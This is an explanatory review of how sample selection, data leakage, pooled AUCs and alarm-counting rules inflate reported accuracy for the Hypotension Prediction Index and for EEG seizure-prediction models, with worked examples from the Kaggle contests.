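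The developers selected their training data by the same rule, which may have damaged the model as well as the test. Every training sample below 75 mmHg could be classified correctly using current pressure alone, so the other features could only add errors there. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the model therefore learned almost entirely from pressure and lost most of what the rest of the waveform might have added. They could not check this directly because the algorithm is proprietary.

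### Why the PPV does not apply at the bedside

The 2018 study used a case-control design, in which researchers first pick the events and non-events and then look back at the readings that preceded them. Its PPV was 93.2% for index values above 39. An independent case-control study by Ranucci and colleagues reported a PPV of 12.6% for values above 85. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the selection fixed the proportion of events in both studies, so neither PPV is the probability that a monitored patient is about to become hypotensive.

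The formula that Romero-Brufau and colleagues used for hospital wards can correct the PPV for the proportion of positive samples, but it also needs a specificity, and a specificity measured on hand-picked negatives is too high. For predictions five minutes ahead, Davies and colleagues found a specificity of 95% with the 2018 selection rule and 84% with all readings, at almost the same sensitivity (86% and 87%). If 5% of readings come before hypotension, these figures give PPVs of 48% and 22%, respectively.

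Enevoldsen and Vistisen propose working forwards instead, by measuring how often hypotension follows an alarm within, say, 3 to 10 minutes. For each episode of hypotension, they would also check whether there was an alarm 3 to 10 minutes before. This approach counts every false alarm, including those on patients whose blood pressure hovers at 70. They acknowledge that it is not obvious what should count as a single prediction.

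They accept a gap between the definitions of hypotension and normal pressure, since a researcher may reasonably ask whether a model can tell a future pressure below 65 from one above 75. The mistake in 2018 was to take the normal sample from the middle of the normal stretch, which restricted the pressure at the time of the prediction as well as the outcome. Ranucci and colleagues avoided this restriction by taking readings from 5 to 7 minutes before both kinds of event. Their AUC was 0.768, though they had only 77 hypotensive events.

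### Current pressure as a baseline

Anaesthetists already watch MAP, and any monitor can sound an alarm when MAP falls below a set value. The index is worth buying only if it predicts better than that alarm. The 2018 study compared the index with a weaker predictor, the change in MAP over the previous few minutes. A patient whose MAP falls from 80 to 70 mmHg is in much more danger than one whose MAP falls from 100 to 90, but the change is the same. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, later measured an AUC of 0.66 for the change in MAP and 0.88 for MAP itself.

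This baseline was already known to be strong. Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025), in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, describe a 2009 public contest to predict long episodes of low pressure in intensive care. The winning methods simply used the pressure shortly before the prediction period and reached about 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with a low PPV.

A French group tried to predict hypotension by drawing a straight line through two pressure readings taken a minute apart and extending it. When they copied the 2018 selection rule, this method predicted hypotension two minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.93. Without that rule, it did no better than current pressure alone.

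By 2022 Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of eight further validation studies. Three used the 2018 selection rule, and three more had similarly skewed ROC curves but did not specify exactly how non-events were chosen. Pooling such studies can't remove a bias that shifts most of their results in the same direction. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a meta-analysis, reported a pooled AUC of 0.89 for the index and rated its predictive ability excellent.

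Only one of the eight studies compared the index with current mean arterial pressure (MAP). *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies, Vistisen and colleagues, 2020) reported an AUC of 0.926 for the index and 0.807 for MAP. Two years later, Vistisen joined Enevoldsen in criticising the index. They noted that the index's ROC curve had the skew expected when negatives are selected by pressure, but the MAP curve did not, although such selection should skew the MAP curve at least as much. They asked that any such comparison use exactly the same samples for both predictors.

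In a position paper in *CON*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) discuss an erratum that retracted the primary conclusion of a published validation study of the index. The study was probably the 2020 comparison, since none of the other seven had tested the index against current pressure. If so, the erratum withdrew the main evidence that the index was better than current pressure. Vistisen and Enevoldsen conclude that the developers need to revalidate or rebuild the index, and that it should have to outperform a free alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg.

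Edwards Lifesciences' marketing relies on the same kind of comparison. Its brochure *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* cites a two-centre retrospective analysis in which the index predicted hypotension better than commonly measured haemodynamic variables did.

### The developers' reply

Davies and colleagues published their answer in 2024. By then, five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards Lifesciences, and most of the others had received fees or research money from it. The company also paid the journal's publication charge. The team pooled data from nine earlier studies, covering 2,022 patients, 24,654 hypotensive events and more than four million readings at 20-second intervals. They tested the index twice, once with the 2018 selection rule and once with every usable reading outside hypotension. The figures below are for patients with an arterial catheter.

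| AUC | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, selected samples | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| Index, all readings | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Current MAP, all readings | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts accurately whichever method one uses. The AUC at five minutes drops by only 0.034 and stays above 0.9. But specificity falls from 95% to 84%, which more than triples the false-positive fraction, from 5% to 16%. At 180 readings an hour, false flags rise from 9 to 29 per hour, before any merging.

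The last row of the table is more damaging, since current pressure did at least as well as the index at all three times. Davies and colleagues attribute this to "mathematical coupling", meaning that any slowly changing quantity predicts its own future. In their data, current heart rate predicted a fall below 60 beats a minute ten minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.973, and the volume of blood pumped per beat also predicted its own future well. They are right about the coupling, but pressure still belongs in the comparison. If pressure alone reaches an AUC of 0.93 for hypotension, a model's AUC of 0.92 does not show that it uses any other information in the waveform.

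They also deny that the index merely tracks pressure. None of its 23 features is MAP itself, and at a MAP of 75 the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98. Pressure explained 77% of the variation in the index. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the relation between index and pressure is curved, so the 77% figure understates how similar the two are for AUC. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between index and pressure in Mulder and colleagues' patients.

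They also argue that a doctor who treated every patient at 72 mmHg, the best pressure threshold in their data, would usually do so unnecessarily, because only 18% of readings at 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. But an alarm set at 72 also goes off at lower pressures, such as 70 and 66, where hypotension is more likely, so its PPV is higher than 18%. The index also has a low PPV. Mukkamala and colleagues found in the study's supplement that, for predictions five minutes ahead, it was below 30% near the standard threshold.

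The index did better in one analysis by Davies and colleagues, in which they counted the readings that each method classified correctly and the other got wrong. The net improvement with the index was 7.6% when they weighted both kinds of error equally, and 45% when they gave non-events ten times as much weight. This suggests that the index has some advantage at the thresholds they compared, though the AUCs show none across all thresholds.

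### How the 2024 study counted hits and misses

The small difference between 0.957 and 0.923 is also hard to interpret because the two tests define positive samples differently. In the selected test, a positive sample came exactly 5 minutes before hypotension. In the test on all readings, a reading was positive if hypotension began at any time in the next 5 minutes. This includes readings taken 20 seconds before hypotension, when the pressure is often already close to 65. These late positives are easier to recognise and may have offset part of the drop in AUC from including difficult negatives. They probably also explain why the AUC on all readings hardly changed between 5 and 15 minutes.

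More strangely, true positives and false negatives were apparently counted in different units. Every 20-second reading above the threshold counted as a true positive if hypotension followed within the search period, and as a false positive if it didn't. But a false negative was a hypotensive event that the index had failed to predict at least two minutes ahead.

Suppose there are ten hypotensive events, each preceded by a five-minute period with 15 readings. The index is above the threshold for only the last three minutes before eight of the events and never passes it before the other two. It flags 72 of the 150 readings, a sensitivity of 48%, and warns of 80% of the events. If the definition counts each missed event as one miss, the result is 72 out of 74, or 97%. If it counts every low reading before a missed event as a miss, the result is 72 out of 102, or 71%. Either way, the calculation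 leaves out the 48 low readings before the eight predicted events.

A rule like this can raise the sensitivity at every threshold, which raises the whole ROC curve. It should not greatly affect the comparison between pressure and the index, because Davies and colleagues analysed pressure in a similar way. However, it makes the AUC of 0.923 unreliable as an absolute figure.

They also removed periods when someone had presumably treated the patient. They had no record of drugs given, so they assumed a treatment whenever a pressure below 75 mmHg rose by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or more than 8 mmHg in two minutes. This rule would also remove periods when the pressure recovered that quickly on its own, and an alarm just before such a recovery would have been false. Removing these periods seems to have mattered little here, since the results were similar when they were kept.

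### Independent comparisons with a pressure alarm

Mulder and colleagues ran the index alongside routine monitoring in 100 patients and checked whether hypotension followed each reading. The AUC for predicting hypotension within five minutes was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current blood pressure. The PPV was 31.9% for the standard index alarm and 32.9% for a pressure alarm at 72 mmHg. An alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index alarm 97% of the time, so they suggest that a pressure threshold could replace the algorithm.

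Comparisons also have to apply the same duration requirement to both alarms. The index's monitor beeps as soon as the value reaches 85 but shows a pop-up only if it stays there for 40 seconds. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, studied 91 patients and found a PPV of 55.6% for the pop-ups, compared with 27.3% for an instant pressure alarm at 72 mmHg. The difference largely disappeared when they required the pressure alarm to last 40 seconds as well, and the index's own instant alarm had a PPV of only 30.6%. On average, the pop-ups came 2.6 minutes before hypotension.

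*Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients*, a study of 41 intensive-care patients with COVID-19, reported a much higher PPV for the same index, 69% at a threshold of 90. These patients had a median of 21 hypotensive events each, and an alarm counted as correct if hypotension followed within 20 minutes, so even a randomly timed alarm had a good chance of being correct.

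A looser definition of the event raises the figure further. A later analysis of 1,683 surgical patients by Davies and colleagues counts an alarm as correct if any of several signs of "haemodynamic instability", such as low blood flow or low resistance in the blood vessels, follows within 15 minutes. It found that 94.6% of alarms were correct at the usual threshold of 85 and 91.4% at a threshold of 50, which suggests that instability was very common in these patients at any time. The 94.6% is weak evidence of the index's accuracy without a figure for how often instability followed readings that raised no alarm.

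Randomised trials have tested whether using the index reduces hypotension, rather than how well the index predicts it. In one trial that Mukkamala and colleagues describe, the median time in hypotension was 8 minutes per patient with the index and a treatment protocol, and 32.7 minutes with standard care. Another trial, with 214 patients, found no difference, but doctors acted on only about half of the alarms. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that the reductions may come from closer attention to blood pressure, which a plain alarm at 75 mmHg might also produce. Michard and colleagues report that a trial with more than 900 patients found no reduction in kidney injury or other complications.

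### One model, three groups of patients

Sample selection also affects models other than the index. Yang, Celi and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Selection Bias*, studied the same problem in a deep-learning model, using real-world samples from a public database. Chaari and colleagues studied it by comparing patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden with two groups from a hospital in Seoul.

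Chaari and colleagues sampled moments at random intervals throughout each operation and did not require normal readings to be above 75. This mattered most in Sweden, where 49% of the non-hypotensive outcomes had a pressure between 65 and 75, compared with 18% to 20% in Seoul. The 2018 limits would have excluded these outcomes. Chaari and colleagues suggest that doctors at Karolinska may aim to keep the pressure near 75 instead of well above it.

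The same kind of neural network was trained on each group and compared with a simple pressure threshold. The gap in the table is the difference in mean pressure between samples that preceded hypotension and samples that did not.

| | Karolinska | Seoul, similar operations | Seoul, other operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 419 | 438 | 1,526 |
| Pressure gap | 2.4 mmHg | 11.2–12.0 mmHg | 11.2–12.0 mmHg |
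| AUC, pressure threshold | 62% | 78% | 80% |
| AUC, neural network | 64% | 80% | 81% |
| AUC, neural network, gap equalised | 72% | 72% | 73% |

The network appears to work better in Seoul than in Sweden in the fourth row, mostly because the groups differ in how far apart the two classes are in pressure. Chaari and colleagues tested this by sorting the samples by pressure and selecting them so that the gap between classes was about 5 mmHg in every group. The AUCs, which had ranged from 64% to 81%, then ranged from 72% to 73%. A researcher can widen the gap by rejecting borderline samples.

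The original gaps are less certain than they appear in the table, because elsewhere the paper gives them as 5.0 mmHg for Karolinska and 16.3 and 18.9 mmHg for the two Seoul groups. If the Karolinska gap was already 5.0 mmHg, equalising the gaps barely changed it, and something else about the reselected samples must have raised the AUC from 64% to 72%.

The network's AUC was 1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than the pressure threshold's, with the largest gain at Karolinska. Chaari and colleagues take this as a sign that waveform details help most when pressure alone is ambiguous. But when they set both methods to a specificity of 80%, the network detected 39% of the positive samples at Karolinska and the pressure threshold detected 40%.

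## What the seizure-prediction contests showed

The developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index selected the samples for their own test, but in two large seizure-prediction contests, held in 2014 and 2016, the organisers selected the samples, withheld the correct answers and gave every entrant the same recordings. This prevented entrants from picking easy comparison samples, but the results were still affected by which clips the organisers included and how they divided and scored them.

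### The 2014 contest

The American Epilepsy Society ran the first contest on Kaggle, a website for data-analysis competitions. In an article on the contest, Mayo Clinic described the existing literature as "difficult to compare and impossible to reproduce", partly because research groups had little incentive to share data. Prize money of up to $15,000 attracted hundreds of developers, most of whom had little or no experience with epilepsy. According to *Crowdsourcing reproducible seizure forecasting in human and canine epilepsy* (2016), 654 participants submitted 17,856 sets of predictions.

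The recordings came from electrodes inside the skulls of five dogs with naturally occurring epilepsy and two people being evaluated for surgery. The organisers cut them into ten-minute clips. For each seizure, six preictal clips covered the hour ending five minutes before it. *Supervised filters for EEG signal in naturally occurring epilepsy forecasting* explains that the five-minute gap leaves time to take a fast-acting drug and keeps seizure activity out of the clips if the epileptologist marked the onset too late. The organisers used only "lead" seizures, which came at least four hours after the previous seizure.

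The contest organizers chose the interictal hours at random, but in the dogs each hour had to be at least a week from any seizure. For the two people the limit was four hours, according to *Epileptic seizure prediction using successive variational mode decomposition and transformers deep learning*. A one-week buffer excludes many more potential false alarms than a buffer of a few hours. With the one-week buffer, preictal and interictal clips also always came from different weeks, so any slow change in the signal could help a model tell them apart.

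To keep the download small, the organisers included a larger share of the preictal recordings than of the interictal ones. About 6% of the test clips were preictal. In a dog with one lead seizure a week, the hour before each seizure would make up 0.6% of the recording.

### One AUC for seven subjects

Kaggle ranked the entries by a single AUC, calculated after pooling the clips of all seven subjects. Korshunova, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Towards improved design and evaluation of epileptic seizure predictors*, reanalysed the contest, in which their own entry had finished ninth. They use two imaginary subjects to illustrate the problem with pooling. The first subject's interictal clips score 0.1 and 0.2, and the preictal clips score 0.3 and 0.4. The second subject's interictal clips score 0.6 and 0.7, and the preictal clips score 0.8 and 0.9.

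Within each subject, every preictal clip scores higher than every interictal clip, so both individual AUCs are 1. Pooling the two subjects gives four clips of each kind, or 16 preictal-interictal pairs. In four of these pairs, a preictal clip from the first subject scores lower than an interictal clip from the second, so the pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75.

A device fitted to one patient never has to make those cross-subject comparisons. With a threshold of 0.25 for the first subject and 0.75 for the second, this model would make no mistakes. But only 20% of the pairs in the contest's final ranking were two clips from the same subject, as calculated from the clip counts that Korshunova and colleagues list.

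The rules allowed entrants to reduce the problem by rescaling their scores. If they rescale each imaginary subject's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, both subjects have scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the pooled AUC rises to 1. But finding a subject's lowest and highest scores requires scoring every test clip, so the rescaled score of an early clip depends on later recordings. A warning device doesn't have those recordings when it must decide whether to sound an alarm.

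Many entrants rescaled their predictions this way, including the top three. To measure the benefit, Korshunova and colleagues rescaled the scores of two standard classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), using each subject's average score and spread. On the clips that decided the ranking, the pooled AUC rose from 0.74 for the SVM and 0.75 for LDA to 0.80 for both, which matched the top entries. Rescaling doesn't change the order of a subject's clips, so neither classifier had become better at separating them. When Korshunova and colleagues took the average and spread from the training data, as a real device could, the pooled AUC did not improve.

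Rescaling lowered the SVM's pooled AUC from 0.84 to 0.66 and LDA's from 0.59 to 0.55 on a further set of clips that the organisers held out until after the contest. One likely reason is that this set had no preictal clips for two of its four dogs. Rescaling stretches such a dog's scores over the same range as the other dogs' scores, so its highest interictal scores fall among their preictal ones.

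### Test clips next to tuning clips

The training clips came from the first half of each subject's recording and the test clips from the second half. Kaggle randomly divided the test clips into a public set (about 40%) and a private set. After each submission, it showed participants their AUC on the public set, and at the end it ranked them on the private set. Participants submitted 27 times on average, so they could keep whichever settings did best on the public clips.

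A random division is fair when the cases are independent, but neighbouring clips of EEG are not independent. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists several features they share, including slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain. Model settings that suit one clip will therefore tend to suit the next, even if they have nothing to do with seizures. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data influences how the model is built. If each clip had an independent 40% chance of entering the public set, about 95% of the six-clip preictal hours would have had clips in both sets.

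Korshunova and colleagues regrouped the clips to measure the effect. They first merged the public and private sets, then added held-out clips from the same period, and finally added held-out clips from later. The table gives the range of AUCs for three models (the SVM, LDA and a neural network), calculated separately for each dog.

| | Public and private clips | With held-out clips from the same period | With later held-out clips |
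|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Dog 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.80–0.87 | – |
| Dog 3 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.79–0.88 | – |
| Dog 4 | 0.80–0.90 | – | 0.76–0.81 |

Adding clips from the same period raised most of the AUCs slightly, which Korshunova and colleagues attribute to the closeness of these clips to the public ones. The evidence is weak, because all the clips added for Dogs 2 and 3 were interictal and may simply have been easy to classify.

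Later clips lowered every AUC. The drop was large for Dog 1, but it rests on very few seizures. Dog 1's held-out data had only six preictal clips, enough for one seizure, compared with 24 in the public and private sets. If the neural network had ranked all six below every interictal clip and otherwise done as well as before, its AUC would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.62, the value Korshunova and colleagues found. LDA's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.54, which is more than one missed seizure can explain, so later interictal clips must also have received higher scores than earlier ones.

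Leakage seems to have been only part of the problem. Korshunova and colleagues tuned the SVM's settings on the public clips but mention no such tuning for LDA, yet LDA's AUC fell furthest. The EEG changes over months, and a model fitted to old recordings becomes less accurate. They conclude that developers need to retrain models regularly or build ones that adapt. They also recommend dividing recordings into consecutive blocks, with the training data first, the tuning data next and the test data last. This order avoids most of the leakage, and the test results then include the loss of accuracy over time that a patient wearing the device would experience.

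### One correct alarm in three

Korshunova and colleagues also tested the three models as simple alarm systems that made one decision per hour of recording. The models did best on Dog 4, predicting all of its seizures with a specificity of almost 90%, but only a third of the alarms were correct. The test data covered 165 hours, about 10 of them preictal. False alarms in a little over 10% of the other 155 hours add up to more than 16, compared with 10 correct alarms.

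Even this PPV is higher than it would be in ordinary life, because the organisers oversampled the preictal hours. At the same sensitivity and specificity, a dog with one lead seizure a week would get about 17 false alarms for each correct one, and more than two false alarms a day. The model's AUC was among the best in the contest.

Results were worse for Dog 1, in which the neural network predicted one of four seizures. The SVM and LDA had similar AUCs on this dog (0.76 each on the clips in this test), but with thresholds chosen on the training data, LDA's specificity was very low and the SVM's was acceptable. A threshold of about 0.2 would have suited both classifiers in both dogs, but Korshunova and colleagues could see this only after examining the test results.

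### The 2016 contest

The second contest used human recordings from the NeuroVista trial, whose implanted device recorded each patient's EEG for between six months and three years. The University of Melbourne's *Seizure Prediction Challenge* (2016), the contest's web page, notes that recordings from inside the skull usually last two weeks at most and often capture only a handful of seizures. The organisers picked the three patients whose seizures had been hardest to predict in the trial. Entrants again classified ten-minute clips and competed on AUC.

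*Ensembling Crowd-Sourced Seizure Prediction Algorithms Using Long-Term Human Intracranial EEG* (Reuben, Karoly and colleagues, 2019) gives the details for each patient. The last row of the table shows the best result by any of the eight top teams that took part in a follow-up on held-out data.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of recording | 559 | 393 | 374 |
| Lead seizures | 231 | 186 | 216 |
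| Preictal share of training clips | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Preictal share of contest test clips | 26% | 6% | 9% |
| Number of held-out clips | 12,003 | 22,630 | 25,079 |
| Preictal share of held-out clips | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| Best AUC on held-out clips | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Kuhlmann, Karoly and colleagues (2018) report in *Epilepsyecosystem.org* that the winning entry's AUC fell by 6.7%, from 0.81 in the contest to about 0.76 on the held-out clips. Because the drop was modest and the held-out set was about 30 times the size of the contest's test set, this result is much more reliable than any result from Dog 1. When the organisers replayed the recordings continuously, the top algorithms predicted nearly twice as many seizures as the original device had, for the same share of time spent in warning.

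Each patient's best AUC came from a different team, so no single algorithm achieved all three. The best AUC over all the held-out clips together was 0.77. This figure again pools subjects, but here pooling can also help a model, because Patient 1 had the largest share of preictal clips. A model that used only the patient's identity, scoring Patient 1's clips highest and Patient 2's lowest, would have an AUC of about 0.61 without predicting anything. The overall AUC of 0.77 is therefore closer to what a trivial rule can achieve than it seems, and the separate figures for each patient are more informative.

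Reuben and colleagues tried to improve on these results by combining the eight teams' algorithms in all 247 possible ways, each with six settings. The best combination raised the overall AUC from 0.77 to 0.79, but no improvement was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of combinations. They suggest that the contest may have reached the limit of what this kind of machine learning can do for these three patients.

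That limit may partly reflect the contest format. Entrants did not know when the interictal clips had occurred relative to the preictal ones, whereas a real device can always use the time. Weighting one team's scores by how often the patient had seizures at that time of day raised its overall AUC from 0.76 to 0.80, a larger gain than the best combination of algorithms had achieved. Removing the times made the task harder than real monitoring in this respect, although the choice of clips made it easier in others.

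Kuhlmann and colleagues conclude that clinically relevant prediction is possible for more patients than researchers had thought. *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution* calls the results promising but points out that they come from only three patients. The organisers chose those three because their seizures were hard to predict, so the AUCs may be lower than they would be for a typical patient in the trial.

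### Random and chronological splits

Researchers outside the contests divide their data in similar ways. The crudest method is to shuffle all the windows and split them between training and testing. With five-second windows, nearly every test window then has a labelled neighbour in the training set. This leak is worse than the one in the 2014 contest, where entrants saw only an overall score for the public clips.

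A common alternative is to test on each seizure in turn after training on the others. This keeps each preictal period whole but often splits the interictal recording. *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. For a patient with four seizures, researchers join all the interictal recordings, cut them into four equal pieces and pair each piece with a seizure. A cut can fall in the middle of a quiet night, so that the model trains on the first half of the night and is tested on the second.

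Zheng and colleagues also tried a stricter division, in which only a seizure can separate one interictal stretch from the next, so the whole stretch before a seizure goes into either training or testing. They could apply it to only 7 of their 22 patients and 26 of the 88 seizures, because many patients had at most one seizure with its own interictal stretch. Researchers with short hospital recordings may have to choose between a test with data leakage and one with very little data.

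Even with clean boundaries, leaving out one seizure at a time lets a model train on data recorded after the seizure it is tested on. In their study of the Boston children, Koutsouvelis and colleagues tested models on a child's second seizure, for example, after training them on the third, fourth and fifth. They warn that this could have inflated their results.

Leakage can also occur before any model is trained. If a researcher uses the whole dataset to pick the most informative electrodes and then splits it, the test data have already influenced the model. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* advises repeating the selection within each training set, and splitting recordings by block, session or person instead of by individual window.

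### Patients the model has never seen

The strictest way to divide the data is to keep all of a test patient's recordings out of training. Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological Issues in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for EEG Seizure Prediction*, compared this with random cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data at random into training and test sets. They used recordings from eight of the Boston children and ten of their own patients.

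| | Random cross-validation | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Boston children | 79% | 50% |
| Accuracy, own patients | 82% | 51% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, Boston children | 64% and 78% | 56% and 44% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, own patients | 65% and 96% | 49% and 55% |

Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% for a model that guesses, whatever its threshold. For unseen patients the sums were 99% and 103%, so the models had learned almost nothing that carried over to a new person. Some of the good results under random cross-validation were also misleading. For one child, the accuracy was 91%, but the sensitivity was 100% and the specificity 0% because the model flagged every window.

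The same group then reviewed the literature in *A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction* (Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues, 2024). Of the 534 articles they examined in full, only 21, or 4%, tested on unseen patients. Researchers in 11 of these first adjusted the model using some of the new patient's recordings. Those in the other ten applied it directly, and their results varied widely. On the Boston recordings, one study reported a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 67%, another 20% and 59%, and a third 85% and 87%. One article reported 100% for both, but the reviewers suspect that it actually divided the data at random.

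Results also vary between datasets. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Jemal and colleagues in which the AUC for unseen patients was 0.69 on the Boston recordings but 0.48, no better than guessing, on the public SIENA dataset. Adapting the model to the new patients' recordings raised the AUCs to 0.75 and 0.61. The 2024 review lists an AUC of 0.52 for what appears to be the same adapted model on SIENA.

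These comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from leakage. Testing on unseen patients instead of shuffled windows removes the neighbouring windows from training, but it also removes everything the model could legitimately learn about the test patient's brain. EEGs differ a great deal between patients, and a model may predict one person's seizures well using signs that don't predict seizures in another.

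The review confuses the two by treating "patient-specific" as another name for random splitting. Chen and colleagues go further and cite the review as showing that over 96% of studies use random or patient-specific splits that permit leakage. But a researcher can fit a model to a patient's early seizures and test it on later ones without leakage between neighbouring windows. Andrade and colleagues did this, and the NeuroVista device worked the same way.

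The right test depends on how much of the patient's own data the device will have before it starts giving warnings. A headset that has to work from the first day needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used in training. An implant that records for several months before giving warnings can be tested chronologically within each patient, with earlier recordings used for training and later ones for testing. Models that are adjusted to a new patient fall between these two cases, and the amount of data used for the adjustment matters. Some studies in the review used all but one of the new patient's seizures, which the reviewers consider unrealistic in a clinic.

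### What the contests contributed

Despite their flaws, the contests made independent checking much easier. Korshunova and colleagues could show the problems with the 2014 scoring because the clips were public and the organisers had prepared held-out data for the leading entrants. The 2016 organisers put the data and the top algorithms online. Other researchers have continued to use the 2014 clips, and *Supervised filters for EEG signal in naturally occurring epilepsy forecasting*, which compares ways of cleaning the signal, comes with public code.

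Hidden labels also prevented entrants from fitting a model directly to the test answers. The held-out sets showed how much of the leaderboard performance carried over to unfamiliar data, which a researcher can't learn by testing only on familiar data. The six top algorithms from 2014 that Korshunova and colleagues list had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82 on the private clips, but 0.59 to 0.79 on the held-out clips.

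A later contest kept even the recordings secret. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* describes how it tested 28 models on more than 4,300 hours of hospital EEG. The models only had to detect seizures, which is easier than predicting them, but the best found only about a third, far fewer than their developers' own results had suggested. Some models with good averages failed completely on particular patients.

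## Turning scores into alarms and counting them

A model's false-alarm rate depends on its window scores and on the rules for when the system sounds an alarm and when that alarm counts as correct. Researchers set these rules differently, so the same scores can give very different results. The rules for sounding an alarm are part of the device and affect what the patient hears, while the rules for counting it as correct affect only the published figure.

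### From scores to alarms

A score can jump for a single window because the patient coughed or chewed. One remedy is smoothing. Chen and colleagues calculate a score every second and average the last 60 before applying the threshold. Another remedy is k-of-n voting, which raises an alarm only if at least k of the last n windows pass the threshold. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An effective fusion model for seizure prediction*, use 30-second windows and require eight out of ten, so an alarm needs four minutes of flagged signal within five minutes. Both methods delay the alarm, and with the eight-of-ten rule it comes at least four minutes after the EEG changes.

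A score that has crossed the threshold may stay above it for an hour or hover around it. Merging joins neighbouring flags into one alarm, often across short gaps. A silent (or refractory) period blocks new alarms for a fixed time after each one, which Zheng and colleagues set to 30 minutes.

Under these rules, lowering the threshold can produce fewer false alarms. Suppose three neighbouring windows score 0.6, 0.45 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 gives two separate alarms, but a threshold of 0.4 merges them into one. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), on warnings of low blood sugar, notes that a silent period can also stop the false-alarm rate from changing steadily with the threshold. A developer with a target false-alarm rate therefore has to try many thresholds.

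The next step is to match alarms with events, using the minimum lead time (L) and the warning period (W). An alarm at time t is correct if an event begins between t + L and t + L + W. Ji and colleagues set L to 5 minutes and W to 30, so the seizure must begin between 5 and 35 minutes after the alarm. The two main results are then:

event sensitivity = events with at least one correct alarm / all events

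false-alarm rate = alarms with no event in their warning period / hours of monitoring

L and W vary widely across studies. In the event-based studies of the Boston recordings listed in *The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models*, the minimum lead time ranges from zero to 5 minutes and the warning period from 10 minutes to two hours. A longer warning period makes each alarm more likely to count as correct. With a minimum lead time of zero, even an alarm that sounds seconds before the seizure counts as correct.

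### One trace under three sets of rules

The table shows an invented six-hour recording with a score every ten minutes and one seizure, which begins at 5:00. Scores in bold pass the threshold of 0.5. The minimum lead time is 5 minutes and the warning period is 30 minutes, so a correct alarm must sound between 4:25 and 4:55.

| Minutes past the hour | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
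| 0:00–1:00 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1:00–2:00 | 0.3 | **0.6** | **0.8** | **0.7** | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| 2:00–3:00 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3:00–4:00 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4:00–5:00 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.7** | **0.8** | **0.9** |
| 5:00–6:00 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first set of rules treats every flag as an alarm. The second adds a 35-minute silent period after each alarm. The third keeps the silent period and also requires three flags in a row.

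| Rules | Alarms | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Event sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | All nine flags | 7 | 1.17 per hour | 100% |
| Silent period | 0:30, 1:20, 3:30, 4:40 | 3 | 0.50 per hour | 100% |
| Three in a row, then silent period | 1:40, 5:00 | 2 | 0.33 per hour | 0% |

The silent period removes more than half of the false alarms with no drawback in this trace. Requiring three flags in a row removes the isolated flags at 0:30 and 3:30, but it also delays the seizure alarm from 4:40 to 5:00, when the seizure is starting. The seizure therefore counts as missed, and the late alarm counts as false. A scorer who ignored late alarms would report 0.17 false alarms per hour instead of 0.33. The AUC is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the scores.

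A rule requiring two flags out of three would have done better than all of these, with one false alarm, at 1:30, and a correct alarm ten minutes before the seizure. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the trace. To test whether it works, a researcher has to choose it using earlier recordings and then apply it to new ones.

### Two readings of one model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of result for the same model in *Seizure Prediction Using Channel-Optimized Intracranial EEG With Variable Interictal and Preictal Durations*. They used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of ten patients, with 49 seizures in all, and trained a neural network for each patient to classify four-second segments. The table shows their results for 48 inter-event hours per patient, a minimum lead time of 5 minutes and a warning period of 60 minutes. The hourly number of false flags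 is calculated from the specificity.

| | By segment | By event |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.6% | 93.9% (46 of 49 seizures) |
| Specificity | 91.2% | – |
| AUC | 0.854 | – |
| False flags or alarms per hour | 79 | 0.12 |

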